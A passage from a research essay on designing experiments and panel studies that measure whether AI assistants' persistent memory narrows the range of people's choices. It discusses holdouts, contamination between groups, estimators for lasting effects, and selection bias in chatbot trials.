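The measure also makes small changes hard to interpret. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini coefficient over all the product types on the site, including those the person did not buy, so the average was about 0.998 in every group. A second purchase of a different type lowers the coefficient. Buyers who saw the purchase-based recommendations bought an average of 2.56 items, compared with 2.44 in the control group, and the extra purchases alone could make their choices look slightly broader.

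The two experiments also measured variety differently, but this cannot fully explain why recommendations concentrated consumption at the shop and spread it out on Spotify. Holtz and colleagues mainly used podcast categories, while Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread over products and product types. Holtz and colleagues also used a similar measure, the concentration of streams among the 1,000 most popular podcasts, and found that streams were spread more evenly with personalization, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

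A better explanation is that the control groups differed. At the shop, the control group saw no recommendations, so people found products in their own ways. The recommendations gave everyone who opened the same page much the same suggestions, based on what other customers had viewed or bought. On Spotify, control-group users of the same gender, age group and country already saw the same ten popular podcasts. Personal recommendations replaced those shared lists with individual ones.

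Netflix researchers also found that a recommender's apparent effect on variety depends on what it is compared with. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), they use a model to estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity ranking would greatly reduce the diversity of viewing, while replacing it with random recommendations would barely increase it.

A memory holdout is more like the Spotify experiment than the shop's, because an assistant without memory still gives everyone much the same advice. Memory might therefore make people's choices less alike even if it narrows each person's choices.

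### Randomizing people, sessions or single memories

A company could also randomize within each user, by switching memory on for some sessions and off for others, or by leaving out individual memories at random. Each user then serves as their own comparison, so differences in taste between users cancel out and the experiment needs fewer participants.

In the MemUse study, forty people talked to a diary chatbot between November 2025 and February 2026, and the software randomly assigned each of their 1,872 sessions to one of seven memory conditions. In the simplest condition, the model read only a summary of earlier conversations. The other six added either the conversations themselves, in varying amounts, or a search for relevant passages. The model could answer from 19.7% to 70.1% of questions about past conversations, depending on the condition, but people's satisfaction hardly differed.

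Sumida and colleagues point out that every condition included the summary, so the experiment cannot show the effect of having no memory. It also measured satisfaction, not breadth. If it had measured breadth, carryover from one condition to the next would have been a further problem. The software updated the summary after each session and passed it to the next, and users could reread summaries before they started. A suggestion made in a session with a rich memory could therefore come up again in a session with only the summary.

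Deleting the summary would not solve this, because people remember too. In the earlier example, a year of memory left people's choices 11% narrower than those of a group without it. If that narrowing is permanent and the company gives everyone memory in a random half of their sessions, everyone's choices end up about 6% narrower. Ruth brings the same habits to sessions with and without memory, so comparing the two shows no effect. Randomizing sessions can measure memory's immediate effect on a choice, but it misses effects that build up in the person over time.

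*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measures the effect of individual memories. An assistant's software retrieves only a limited set of stored memories for the model to read. Behnam and Wang reserve some places in that set for memories chosen at random with known probability, then compare the model's answers with and without each one. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory appears in a reserved place five or six times.

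The effect of a memory on an answer is the product of two quantities:

*effect of a stored memory = chance that the software retrieves it × effect once retrieved*

If the software never retrieves a memory, deleting it changes nothing, so a useful memory can look useless. In the researchers' tests, changing what was in storage left the retrieved text the same 52.2% of the time. The same problem can occur in a holdout. Even if Ruth is in the memory group, she effectively has no memory for restaurants if the software never retrieves her restaurant notes when she asks about dinner. The company should log what the software retrieves as well as what it stores.

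This method would help identify which memories change a suggestion, but it cannot measure narrowing over a year. Behnam and Wang measured the quality of answers to test questions, and no person made any choices. Leaving out one memory at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. If Ruth's assistant has five notes about Thai food, removing any one of them may not change its suggestions, even though removing all five would. If the assistant has been suggesting Thai restaurants for months, leaving out a note tonight does not undo the habits she has formed. To measure accumulated influence, the company has to randomly assign each person to have memory or not, and keep them in the same group throughout the study.

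### Contamination between the groups

Assigning whole people to groups does not fully isolate the groups from each other. Contamination occurs when the holdout group is exposed to memory indirectly, or when the memory group misses some of it. If memory reduces breadth by 10% and 30% of the holdout group gets the full effect through another assistant that remembers them, the difference between the groups will be only about 7%.

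Other assistants are probably the hardest source to control. A company that withholds memory from Ruth cannot stop her from asking a competitor's product where to eat, and she has more reason to do so if her usual assistant keeps forgetting what she likes. Researchers can ask participants which other assistants they use and measure their purchases wherever they make them. They should not exclude participants who switch assistants, because withholding memory may have caused the switch.

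Shared accounts cause a different problem. If Ruth shares an account with her husband, who likes steakhouses, the assistant's memory combines their tastes, and the account's choices look broader than either person's. One person can also appear as several. Lee and Hosanagar's testing company combined internet addresses, cookies and logins to recognize people across devices, but they acknowledge that it could have missed some people who switched devices, who could then have been placed in both groups. Assigning accounts instead of devices reduces this risk, though many people have separate accounts for work and home.

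Friends and relatives also pass on recommendations, a problem Pappalardo and colleagues warn about. Assigning whole households to one group would remove much of the influence between people who live together, and assigning whole towns would remove more. But people in the same town differ less from one another than people chosen at random, so the experiment needs many more participants to be equally precise. Assigning by household is a reasonable compromise for studying choices of restaurants and films.

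A holdout cannot detect influences that affect both groups equally. For example, if a company trains its next model on conversations with people whose assistant has memory, the model may learn to suggest a narrower range of options to everyone. Breadth would then fall in both groups, and the difference between them would stay the same.

### Tests that companies already run

Large platforms already have most of what a memory holdout would require. Netflix regularly withholds updates from a small share of its subscribers to measure long-term progress. Aridor, Chou and colleagues analysed a Netflix experiment that covered 8.56 million people, and its effects were stable or growing over the 60 days. People with the updated recommender played 0.62% more titles in total, counting each episode separately, and 1.2% more distinct titles. Viewing across the whole group also became slightly less concentrated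 on the most popular titles. These figures don't measure whether individual viewers watched a wider range of genres, but researchers could use the same records to find out.

*RecGroupMemory* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2027) reports two tests on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a language model helped plan recommendations. In each test, the model planned with memory for one set of users and without it for another. The comparison had the same form as withholding an assistant's persistent memory from some users, although the memory on Taobao described groups of shoppers instead of individuals.

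With a basic memory, 1.58% more people made a purchase through the recommendations, even though 0.42% fewer clicked on a product and 0.50% fewer opened a product page. In the other test, where the software also revised the memory using the previous day's results, 1.78% more people made a purchase. Shoppers with the basic memory may have considered fewer products before they bought one, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error.

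The paper reports sales, clicks and page views, but not the variety of what people bought. Two people with the same number of orders would count equally in its results, even if one bought from ten categories and the other from two. Taobao could measure this difference by calculating each shopper's choice entropy from the same order records.

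## Separating a lasting change in the person from the assistant's current output

Suppose a company runs a memory holdout for a year. At the end, the choice entropy of people's restaurant meals averages 1.45 without memory and 1.20 with it, or 4.3 effective kinds of restaurant against 3.3. The company assigned memory at random, so memory caused the gap, but it could have done so in two ways. The assistant may be offering Ruth fewer kinds of restaurant, in which case she would eat as widely as ever if it offered more. Or a year of Thai dinners may have changed Ruth, so that she would now pick Thai food even from a full list.

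If the assistant is only offering Ruth a narrower range of options, the effect is in its current output, and the company can undo it in a day by turning memory off or telling the assistant to vary its suggestions. If Ruth has come to want a narrower range, that change stays with her when she deletes the memory or moves to another assistant. Both can happen at once, so a study has to estimate how much of the 0.25 gap comes from each.

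### Giving both groups the same product

Google faced a similar problem with search advertisements. More ads may bring in more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads can learn to ignore them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls this change user learning, and its methods for measuring it have become standard. Partly because of the results, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

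The simplest method is the post-period test. For several months, one group gets the new treatment and the other doesn't. Then the researcher gives both groups the same product and compares them again, so any remaining gap must come from what they experienced earlier. The researcher also compares the groups before the treatment starts, to check that they were alike to begin with.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that leaving the treatment running and watching whether the gap grew failed at Google. The immediate effect of a treatment drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the software, and even a small drift can obscure the slower change in people. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for the drift with a statistical model.

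In the memory study, the company would turn memory off for everyone after twelve months. Suppose the people who used to have memory then average 1.35, while the others stay at 1.45. The lasting change is a fall of 0.10. The other 0.15 of the original gap disappeared when memory was turned off, so it was an effect of the assistant's current output.

The main drawback of a post-period is that it gives no result until the treatment ends, and the treatments in Google's studies usually lasted about three months.

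### Comparing long-exposed and newly exposed people

Google's cookie-cookie-day design gives results while the treatment is still running. It takes its name from cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser. One fixed group of browsers gets the new treatment every day. Each day, the software also picks a fresh random group from a large pool that otherwise sees the ordinary page, and gives it the new treatment for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of page on that day, but one has seen it for months and the other almost never. The estimate of the lasting change at time *t* is

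*L(t) = average of the long-exposed group at t − average of the newly exposed group at t*

Seasons and software updates affect both averages equally, so they cancel out.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used the same design in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, but with member accounts, which identify people more reliably than cookies. In one test, about a million members always saw ads at a higher density. Another group of about 50 million saw that density only 0.42% of the time and the normal density otherwise. The lasting change in how often people clicked on ads was much smaller than the immediate effect, but most of the lasting changes had not levelled off after three months.

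Less active members changed more gradually. The same is likely true of people who use an assistant, because someone who asks where to eat once a week sees far fewer suggestions than someone who asks every day. A study of mostly occasional users would have to run longer.

### Difference-in-differences

Cookie-cookie-day requires a company to keep assigning new people to the treatment. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a method for Microsoft that needs only an ordinary experiment with two groups. They assume that the average outcome in period *t* is

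*baseline + effect of period t + (immediate effect + L(t)) if treated*

The treated group's change since the first period contains the lasting change and the effect of the calendar. The control group's change contains only the effect of the calendar. Subtracting one from the other leaves the lasting change:

*L(t) = [treated(t) − treated(1)] − [control(t) − control(1)]*

Suppose for now that the company builds each person's memory from old chats on the first day and never updates it. In the first month, entropy averages 1.54 without memory and 1.39 with it. By the twelfth month, the averages are 1.45 and 1.20. Entropy fell by 0.09 without memory and by 0.19 with it, so *L* is −0.10. A cookie-cookie-day comparison would give the same answer, because people who received such a memory only in the twelfth month would average 1.30, which is 0.10 above the long-exposed group.

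Sadeghi and colleagues applied the method to a test on Microsoft's news homepage, where a button that opened the Mail app had replaced one for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank day by day, and the estimate of user learning was negative and statistically significant. The researchers believe that people clicked because they were confused and stopped once they understood the change. A company that looked only at the average would have concluded that the new button was a success.

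If the immediate effect changes over time, for instance because memory matters more at Christmas, the method wrongly counts that as a change in people. Cookie-cookie-day avoids this error because both of its groups have the treatment on the same day.

### Precision, and people who leave

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that their method is also more precise than a staggered version of Google's design, in which a new group starts the treatment in each period. If *n* people are divided equally among *k* groups, the variance of the staggered estimate is 2*kσ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of one person's score. For difference-in-differences, with only two groups, it is 8(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the same person's scores in two periods. The staggered design needs 13 groups for a year of monthly measurements. If *ρ* is 0.5, it would need 6.5 times as many people to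 be equally precise.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in simulations where people joined the experiment on different days. The 95% confidence intervals for user learning averaged 0.76 wide with cookie-cookie-day and 1.08 with difference-in-differences. In this setting, difference-in-differences uses only the people who joined on the first day and compares four small averages instead of two. If those four averages were unrelated, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, which matches the result. Following the same people helps only if each person's behaviour is fairly stable from one period to the next.

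The paper's own method reduces the width to 0.38 by using every available comparison. Suppose some people get memory in January, others in February, and so on. To estimate the lasting change after three months, the researcher can compare January's starters with April's in April, February's with May's in May, and March's with June's in June. The multi-cohort estimator averages these comparisons and gives more weight to the more precise ones:

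*L(t) = Σ w_k L_k(t)*, with *w_k* proportional to *1 / variance of L_k(t)*

Here *L_k(t)* is the comparison that uses the people who started in period *k*, and the weights add up to 1. The simulations covered 100 experiments of one to two weeks, with artificial effects added to real click records from 41,768 users. The gain was much smaller for the long-run effect, with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for the older methods. The long-run figure depends on a forecast as well as on the measurements.

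Simionato and colleagues also warn about users who leave. In another set of simulations, putting ads between streams raised clicks per active user by 0.32 in the first week and by almost nothing in the long run. But the ads drove people away, and the estimated change in clicks over a user's remaining time on the service was −0.70. A company that measured only clicks per active user might conclude that the ads did no harm.

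People who leave could distort a study of breadth even more. Those who tire of repeated suggestions probably like variety, so if they stop using the assistant, average breadth among the remaining users falls even though nobody's tastes have changed. Researchers can record zero clicks for someone who has left, but they can't record zero entropy, because that would mean the person kept choosing the same kind of thing.

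### Extrapolating to the long run

Few companies will run an experiment until people stop changing. Researchers therefore often fit a curve to the estimates they have:

*L(t) = γ + α e^(−βt)*

The curve approaches *γ* as time passes. Its initial distance from *γ* is *α*, and *β* sets how fast that distance shrinks. Hohnhold and colleagues found that curves of this shape, all with the same *β*, fitted reasonably well to people's responses to ten changes in Google's ads.

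Suppose *L* is 0 at the start of the memory study, −0.06 after six months and −0.10 after twelve. The second half-year added two thirds as much as the first. If that ratio holds for each later half-year, *L* approaches −0.18. (In the formula, *γ* is −0.18, *α* is 0.18 and *β* is 0.068 per month.) Adding the immediate effect of −0.15 gives a long-run effect of −0.33, or 28% fewer effective kinds of restaurant.

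A small error in one estimate can change such forecasts a lot. If the six-month estimate had been −0.055 instead of −0.06, the predicted limit would be −0.30, and if it had been −0.065, the limit would be −0.14. Most studies are far too imprecise to detect an error of 0.005 in entropy. In 14-day simulations by Sadeghi and colleagues, the staggered design estimated *β* with a standard error of 2.1, although the true value of *β* was only 0.33.

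In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. On social media, the effect of a change in ranking on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. At that rate, a two-week test would show less than a third of the final effect, and a three-month test nearly nine tenths. Other effects are slower. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts thought effects rarely change direction, but one did when Facebook sent people fewer notifications. The time they spent there fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

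Another way to forecast a new experiment's long-term effect is to combine its early results with a large collection of past experiments, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) does. Sigerson and colleagues report that such predictions work well only among experiments of the same kind, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A company would therefore first have to build up a collection of experiments on memory, because a rule learned from tests of notifications could be badly wrong about memory.

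### When the system has learned too

In the example so far, the assistant's memory is complete on the first day and never changes. A real one usually starts nearly empty and fills up with use. In the twelfth month, it holds a year of notes about restaurants for the long-exposed group and none for the newly exposed group.

Cookie-cookie-day then overstates the lasting change. An empty memory hardly changes the assistant's suggestions, so newly exposed people average about 1.45, the same as people whose assistant has no memory. Long-exposed people average 1.20. The method would estimate a lasting change of −0.25, although only −0.10 of that is a change in the people and the rest comes from the assistant's fuller memory of them. Difference-in-differences also overstates the lasting change, because an empty memory produces almost no gap in the first month.

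The opposite error is also possible, because a full memory that helped the assistant find unfamiliar restaurants could hide a real narrowing of Ruth's tastes.

Past exposure changes both the person and the system's record of that person. The two change together in an ordinary experiment, and collecting more data won't separate their effects. The researcher has to intervene in the personalization so that the assistant treats some people with the same history differently.

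A post-period test can also fail if the system keeps what it learned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to sleep more. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In the randomly chosen group that received the promotion, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

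Luo and colleagues found that the recommender had also changed, so the difference in total use after the campaign can't be attributed only to a lasting change in the viewers. Viewers had reacted in ways that showed an interest in celebrities, and the platform kept showing them more celebrity videos. Both groups had the same software after the campaign, but it used different records for each. Some viewers may also have acquired a new taste, but the difference in total use can't show how much each cause contributed.

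### Crossing past exposure with present memory

A two-by-two design can separate the person from the record. For a year, as in the holdout's main test, the company records memories for everybody but uses them for only half, so the other half have a silent memory. After the year, the company randomly turns the use of memory on or off within each half. The average entropies might be:

| Past year | Memory off now | Memory on now |
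|---|---|---|
| Memory recorded but unused | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Memory used | 1.35 | 1.20 |

The lasting change is the fall of 0.10 down either column, and the current-output effect is the fall of 0.15 across either row. Together they add up to the original gap of 0.25. Silent recording makes the right-hand column useful because people who get memory for the first time already have a year of notes.

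Real results will rarely be this clear. Suppose the people who had memory throughout averaged 1.12 instead of 1.20. Past use of memory would then lower entropy by 0.10 with memory off and by 0.18 with memory on. The extra 0.08 might come from the records, which fill up with use with choices the assistant suggested, or from Ruth, who may have got used to accepting the first suggestion.

To find out, the company could give some people in both halves a memory frozen on the day the study began, so that neither half's frozen records would contain choices that memory had influenced. If the extra 0.08 disappeared, it came from the records, and if it remained, it came from a change in the people. The study would have to be large, because estimating the extra effect as precisely as the average lasting change takes four times as many participants.

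The comparison with memory off is the cleanest measure of lasting change, because what the assistant has stored cannot affect it.

### How long a washout should last

During the washout, the researcher turns the assistant's memory off to see whether the effect fades. The first days can mislead, because people who had memory must explain their tastes again, while people who never had it notice no change. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on arithmetic and reading tasks with an AI assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. A change that appears so quickly may be partly a reaction to losing the help, and a researcher who tests only on the first day cannot tell that reaction from a habit that would last for months.

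Plans made while memory was on can also affect choices after it is turned off. Ruth, for example, may have already booked three Thai dinners. Sigerson and colleagues mention a platform that ignores the first few days of every experiment because people react to anything new. For restaurants, ignoring the first two weeks would be safer.

After that, the researcher needs enough choices to measure breadth, but a long measurement period can hide that an effect is fading. Ruth takes ten weeks to eat out 20 times. If a lasting change of 0.10 halves every four weeks, its average over those ten weeks is just under 0.05, so the researcher would report about half the initial change and miss that it was fading.

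Shorter blocks solve this if the study has many participants and uses a measure that works with few choices. For example, the researcher can take every pair of meals a person ate in the same two weeks and count how often both were at the same kind of restaurant. With four meals there are six pairs. One person's result is very noisy, but unlike entropy, it is not biased by the small number of meals. The average over thousands of people can therefore show the change from one two-week block to the next.

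A sensible plan is to follow both groups for about three months after the first two weeks. If the effect halves every month, an eighth of it will remain by then. If the gap between the groups has hardly changed, the effect is durable enough to matter, even if it would fade over several years. The company must not restore memory to either group during those months, a mistake that left Spotify's podcast experiment with only about three weeks of clean data. The study should report how fast the effect fades, because "lasting" could describe a change that persists for a month or one that persists for a decade.

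### Choices made away from the assistant

Even with memory off, the assistant influences what people choose. If it sends both groups to the same popular bistro, their meals will look alike even if their own preferences differ. The strongest test of a lasting change is therefore a choice people make without the assistant.

Researchers could give everyone the same printed list of 60 local restaurants, in random order, and ask them to pick ten they might win vouchers for. Because everyone does the same task, it doesn't matter that Ruth normally chooses for herself only on special occasions. A printed list also avoids other software that may have adapted to her. A food-delivery app that recorded a year of Thai orders could keep recommending Thai food long after the assistant no longer had a record of them, just as the video platform kept showing celebrities. Purchase records would then show whether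 people's everyday choices follow the same pattern as their voucher choices.

Studies of creativity have used tests of this kind with assistants. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) suggests that language models can improve people's work during use but may weaken their unaided work afterwards. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer, randomly assigning 61 students to work with or without ChatGPT for five days. Both groups worked without it on the day before, the day after, and day 30. One task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and the researchers counted how many categories of use each student thought of, a simple measure of breadth.

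On the last day that some students had ChatGPT, they covered an average of 8.7 categories, while the other students covered 5.6. The next day, when nobody had ChatGPT, the averages were 5.7 and 5.8. On day 30, they were 5.4 and 4.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT broadened individual students' answers while they used it, but the researchers found no lasting change in either direction.

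The former users' answers were still more alike than the other group's. On day 30, the average similarity between answers was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 in the other group, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Before the experiment, the groups were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36. This is convergence without narrowing, and ChatGPT's current output can't explain it because nobody was using ChatGPT at that point. The evidence is thin because the day-30 figures come from one task, listing uses for a sponge. The study also predates ChatGPT's persistent memory, so it tested the effect of having an assistant at all.

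## Panel studies, selection and dropout

Companies can withhold memory from a random share of their users. Outside researchers can't, but they can recruit a panel, a group of people they measure repeatedly. They can assign memory at random within the panel, either by building versions of a chatbot with and without it or by paying a random half of the members to switch memory on in the assistants they already use. Or they can leave everyone's settings alone and record who uses memory and how each member's choices change.

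A panel can follow Ruth across every assistant, restaurant and shop she uses, which no single company can do. But it depends on volunteers, who may be unusual and may leave before a slow effect appears.

### What panel members can supply

Surveys are the cheapest source, but people can report their own AI use very inaccurately. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. About 11% said yes. The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of the studies those people had completed, and found that 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one. The two groups differ, but if the roughly 63% of survey respondents who used ChatGPT weekly behaved like the 408,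 at least 43% of all respondents should have said yes.

Chat logs are more reliable. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from 300 people, who obtained them under European data-protection law and donated them through the researchers' website. Dash and colleagues took their 80 histories from this collection. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded new users, for whom the assistant is still building up its memory. ChatGPT's export no longer seems to include memory entries, so researchers would have to ask panel members to copy them out, perhaps once a month.

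People who donate their logs also differ from people who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, donated their conversations. Users who had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them were more likely to donate, while those who used them most intensively were less likely. A study based on donated logs could therefore miss some of the people an assistant has had the most opportunity to influence.

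The best evidence about breadth would link chats to choices made elsewhere, and Sehgal and colleagues show that such links are possible. Of 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, 425 later shared their Prolific records too. Researchers could similarly link Ruth's chats to her card statements to include the meals she chose without the assistant. But some people drop out with each extra request, and one company's logs cover only part of a person's AI use. Among the donors, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month.

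A panel member might also let an assistant fill in the survey. Ruth's assistant would then describe her tastes from its memory, and the researchers would be measuring that memory instead of Ruth. This seems rare. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, though in more than half of those the AI supplied answers about personal matters such as attitudes and preferences. Since 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, excluding a few people would remove most of the problem if researchers could identify them.

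### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

Participants first answered a long survey about their lives, tastes and values. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of all the person's earlier conversations, updated after each session. The survey chatbot received a profile written from the person's survey answers. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

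People felt closer to the chatbot with every session (d = 0.19 per session), but closeness rose hardly any faster with memory (an extra d = 0.03, not distinguishable from zero). Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. If the researchers had given everyone memory, they would have seen closeness rise day after day and might have credited the memory. (These d values are larger than they would be on the scale used for the catalogue test, because the researchers divided by the variation left after allowing for each person's own level.)

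Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. The researchers counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts people disclosed in their messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. But people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. If the difference in counts is real, it would contribute to the first step of the suspected loop, because people who disclose more give the assistant more to store.

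After the last session, people also did a task in which an AI suggested alternative uses for a household item. Those who had talked to the memory chatbot accepted slightly more of the task AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did (d = 0.17), but no more of its impossible ones. This is weak evidence that memory might make people more willing to take suggestions. Both this result and the one for counted disclosures came from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so either could be due to chance.

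The trial lasted only five days and did not measure breadth of choice. The chat logs are also weak evidence of how widely people's interests ranged, because the researchers set each day's topic. The trial's finding about closeness is therefore no evidence that memory leaves people's choices unchanged over a year.

### When memory comes with other instructions

After the first session, the memory group was less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group (d = −0.35). But the memory chatbot had no earlier session to draw on, so memories can't have caused the difference.

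The chatbots' instructions probably caused the gap, and Akbulut and colleagues name them as a possible cause in a footnote. They told the control chatbot to be a helpful conversation partner, but told the memory and survey chatbots that they were personalized assistants, that very few of their answers should be generic, and that they should match the user's tone. The survey group showed a similar gap after the first session (d = −0.41). The researchers also suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but this explanation fits only the survey group.

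In this bundled treatment, several things change at once, so the comparison shows only their combined effect. For example, the personalized chatbots' instructions included the warning "Do not fixate on a single user detail across multiple turns", which could itself prevent narrowing. The instructions also gave the example of suggesting a new Thai restaurant to someone who likes spicy food and trying new cuisines. If the example had suggested the user's favourite Thai restaurant instead, the same memory might have produced narrower suggestions.

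Separating the parts requires four groups:

| | No memories supplied | Memories supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | A | B |
| Instructions to personalize | C | D |

The trial compared A with D, but the effect of the memories themselves is the difference between C and D, or between A and B if the assistant has no special instructions. On the first day, the memory group was in effect group C because it had the instructions but no memories yet, so the first-day gap can be used to correct roughly for the instructions. The memory group's advice uptake began 0.34 points below the control group's and rose about 0.02 points per session faster, so by the fifth session the gap was about 0.26. Subtracting the first-day gap leaves a change of 0.08 in favour of memory, which is indistinguishable from zero. This correction assumes that the instructions had the same effect all week, though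 an instruction to personalize may matter more once the assistant has memories to use.

Group C also has a practical problem, since a chatbot that must personalize without any information may ask more personal questions or guess. It might be better to give the chatbot memories of about the same length that don't reveal the user's tastes, such as their time zone and past technical questions. This would also control for the effect Jain and colleagues found, that even unrelated conversations can make a model more agreeable.

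Researchers who want to know how a product affects its users may prefer to test memory and instructions together, because companies sell them that way. But the result can't support a claim that memory was responsible for the effect.

### Longer trials, and how many people they need

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested memory as a secondary part of a longer trial. In it, 2,028 British adults agreed to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial mainly studied the effects of a chatbot behaving more like a friend, so the researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship. They also randomly assigned 999 people to a version that received summaries of past conversations and instructions to use them, and 997 to a version without memory.

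People whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot didn't. Memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their emotional or social health. It did move their view of the chatbot about 3 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and they rated AI about 4.5 points more conscious. These effects also come from memories and instructions combined, so they can't be attributed to the memories alone.

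The trial did not include breadth among its outcomes, but its records may contain a simple measure of it. People picked conversation topics from menus of 25, up to 20 times each. The researchers could compare how varied these choices were between people whose assistant had memory and those whose assistant did not. This would be a limited test, since people may be inclined to work through all the topics on a short menu.

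The trial shows why a study's length matters. People found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a one-day test would have overestimated the later difference almost threefold.

Such trials typically last four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for that long, but many trials are much smaller. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days on either a companion chatbot or word games. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 76% stayed to the end. *MEM-STRESS* had 60 participants and 13 sessions over four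 weeks.

These trials are too short to detect slow narrowing, and running them longer might help more than recruiting more people. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that 380 people per group would give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30. If breadth falls by 1% a month, as in the earlier example, and its standard deviation across people is 30% of the average, the gap is about d = 0.38 after a year, which a trial of that size would probably detect. After four weeks the gap is only about d = 0.03, and the trial would need roughly 100 times as many people to detect it.

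### When people choose memory for themselves

Panels without random assignment can run longer because researchers don't have to supply a chatbot. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. However, people who choose to use memory differ from people who don't.

Someone with settled habits has good reason to keep memory on, because her past choices reliably predict what she wants next. Someone who wants a different cuisine every week may find it irritating and switch it off. Memory users would then have narrower tastes even if memory had no effect.

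Selection can also enter through recruitment. *MEM-STRESS* compared two chatbots that remembered past conversations, one of which also remembered data from a ring that tracked the wearer's sleep and heart rate. People's groups depended on which of two recruitment flyers they answered and whether a ring was available. One flyer invited them to "experience a smart wearable ring", which probably attracted people who like gadgets. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% among those with the ring and 3.6% among the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but even a significant one might have reflected who answered which flyer.

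Comparing each person with herself removes part of this problem. Suppose researchers count the different kinds of restaurant among each person's last 20 meals, before and after some of the panel turn memory on:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned memory on | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Left memory off | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 |

Afterwards, memory users eat at 1.1 fewer kinds than the others, but 0.8 of that gap existed before anyone had memory. Difference-in-differences leaves a fall of 0.3 as the estimated effect of memory. With many measurements per person, researchers get this estimate from a fixed-effects model:

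*B_it = a_i + c_t + δ M_it + e_it*

Here *B_it* is the breadth of person *i* at time *t*, *a_i* is that person's own level, *c_t* is whatever affects everyone at time *t*, and *M_it* is 1 when her assistant's memory is on and 0 when it is off. *a_i* includes the effect of everything about her that stays the same, even things the researchers never measured, such as her upbringing or a lasting dislike of seafood.

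Person fixed effects don't account for things that change over time. Ruth might turn on the assistant's memory in the month she starts a demanding job, because she has less time to think about dinner, and the job could narrow her choices even if the assistant had no effect. Or she may turn memory on because she has already begun to settle on a few favourites. Researchers can look for the second pattern by checking whether people's range of choices was already narrowing in the months before they turned memory on.

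The model can also miss an effect that lasts after memory is turned off. The same problem arises when a company switches memory on and off between sessions. If Ruth turns memory off after a year but keeps her narrower habits, the model finds little difference between her months with and without it. The model can compare the breadth of a person's choices with and without memory only if that person switches. Where memory is on by default, few people may switch, and those who do may be unusual.

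### Which change came first

Researchers often try to settle the direction of cause and effect by timing. If heavy use of memory comes before a fall in breadth more often than the reverse, memory looks like the cause. A cross-lagged panel model tests both directions at once. The version with personal intercepts, set out in general form in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (2026), first divides each measurement into three parts:

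*B_it = μ_t + η_i + w_it*

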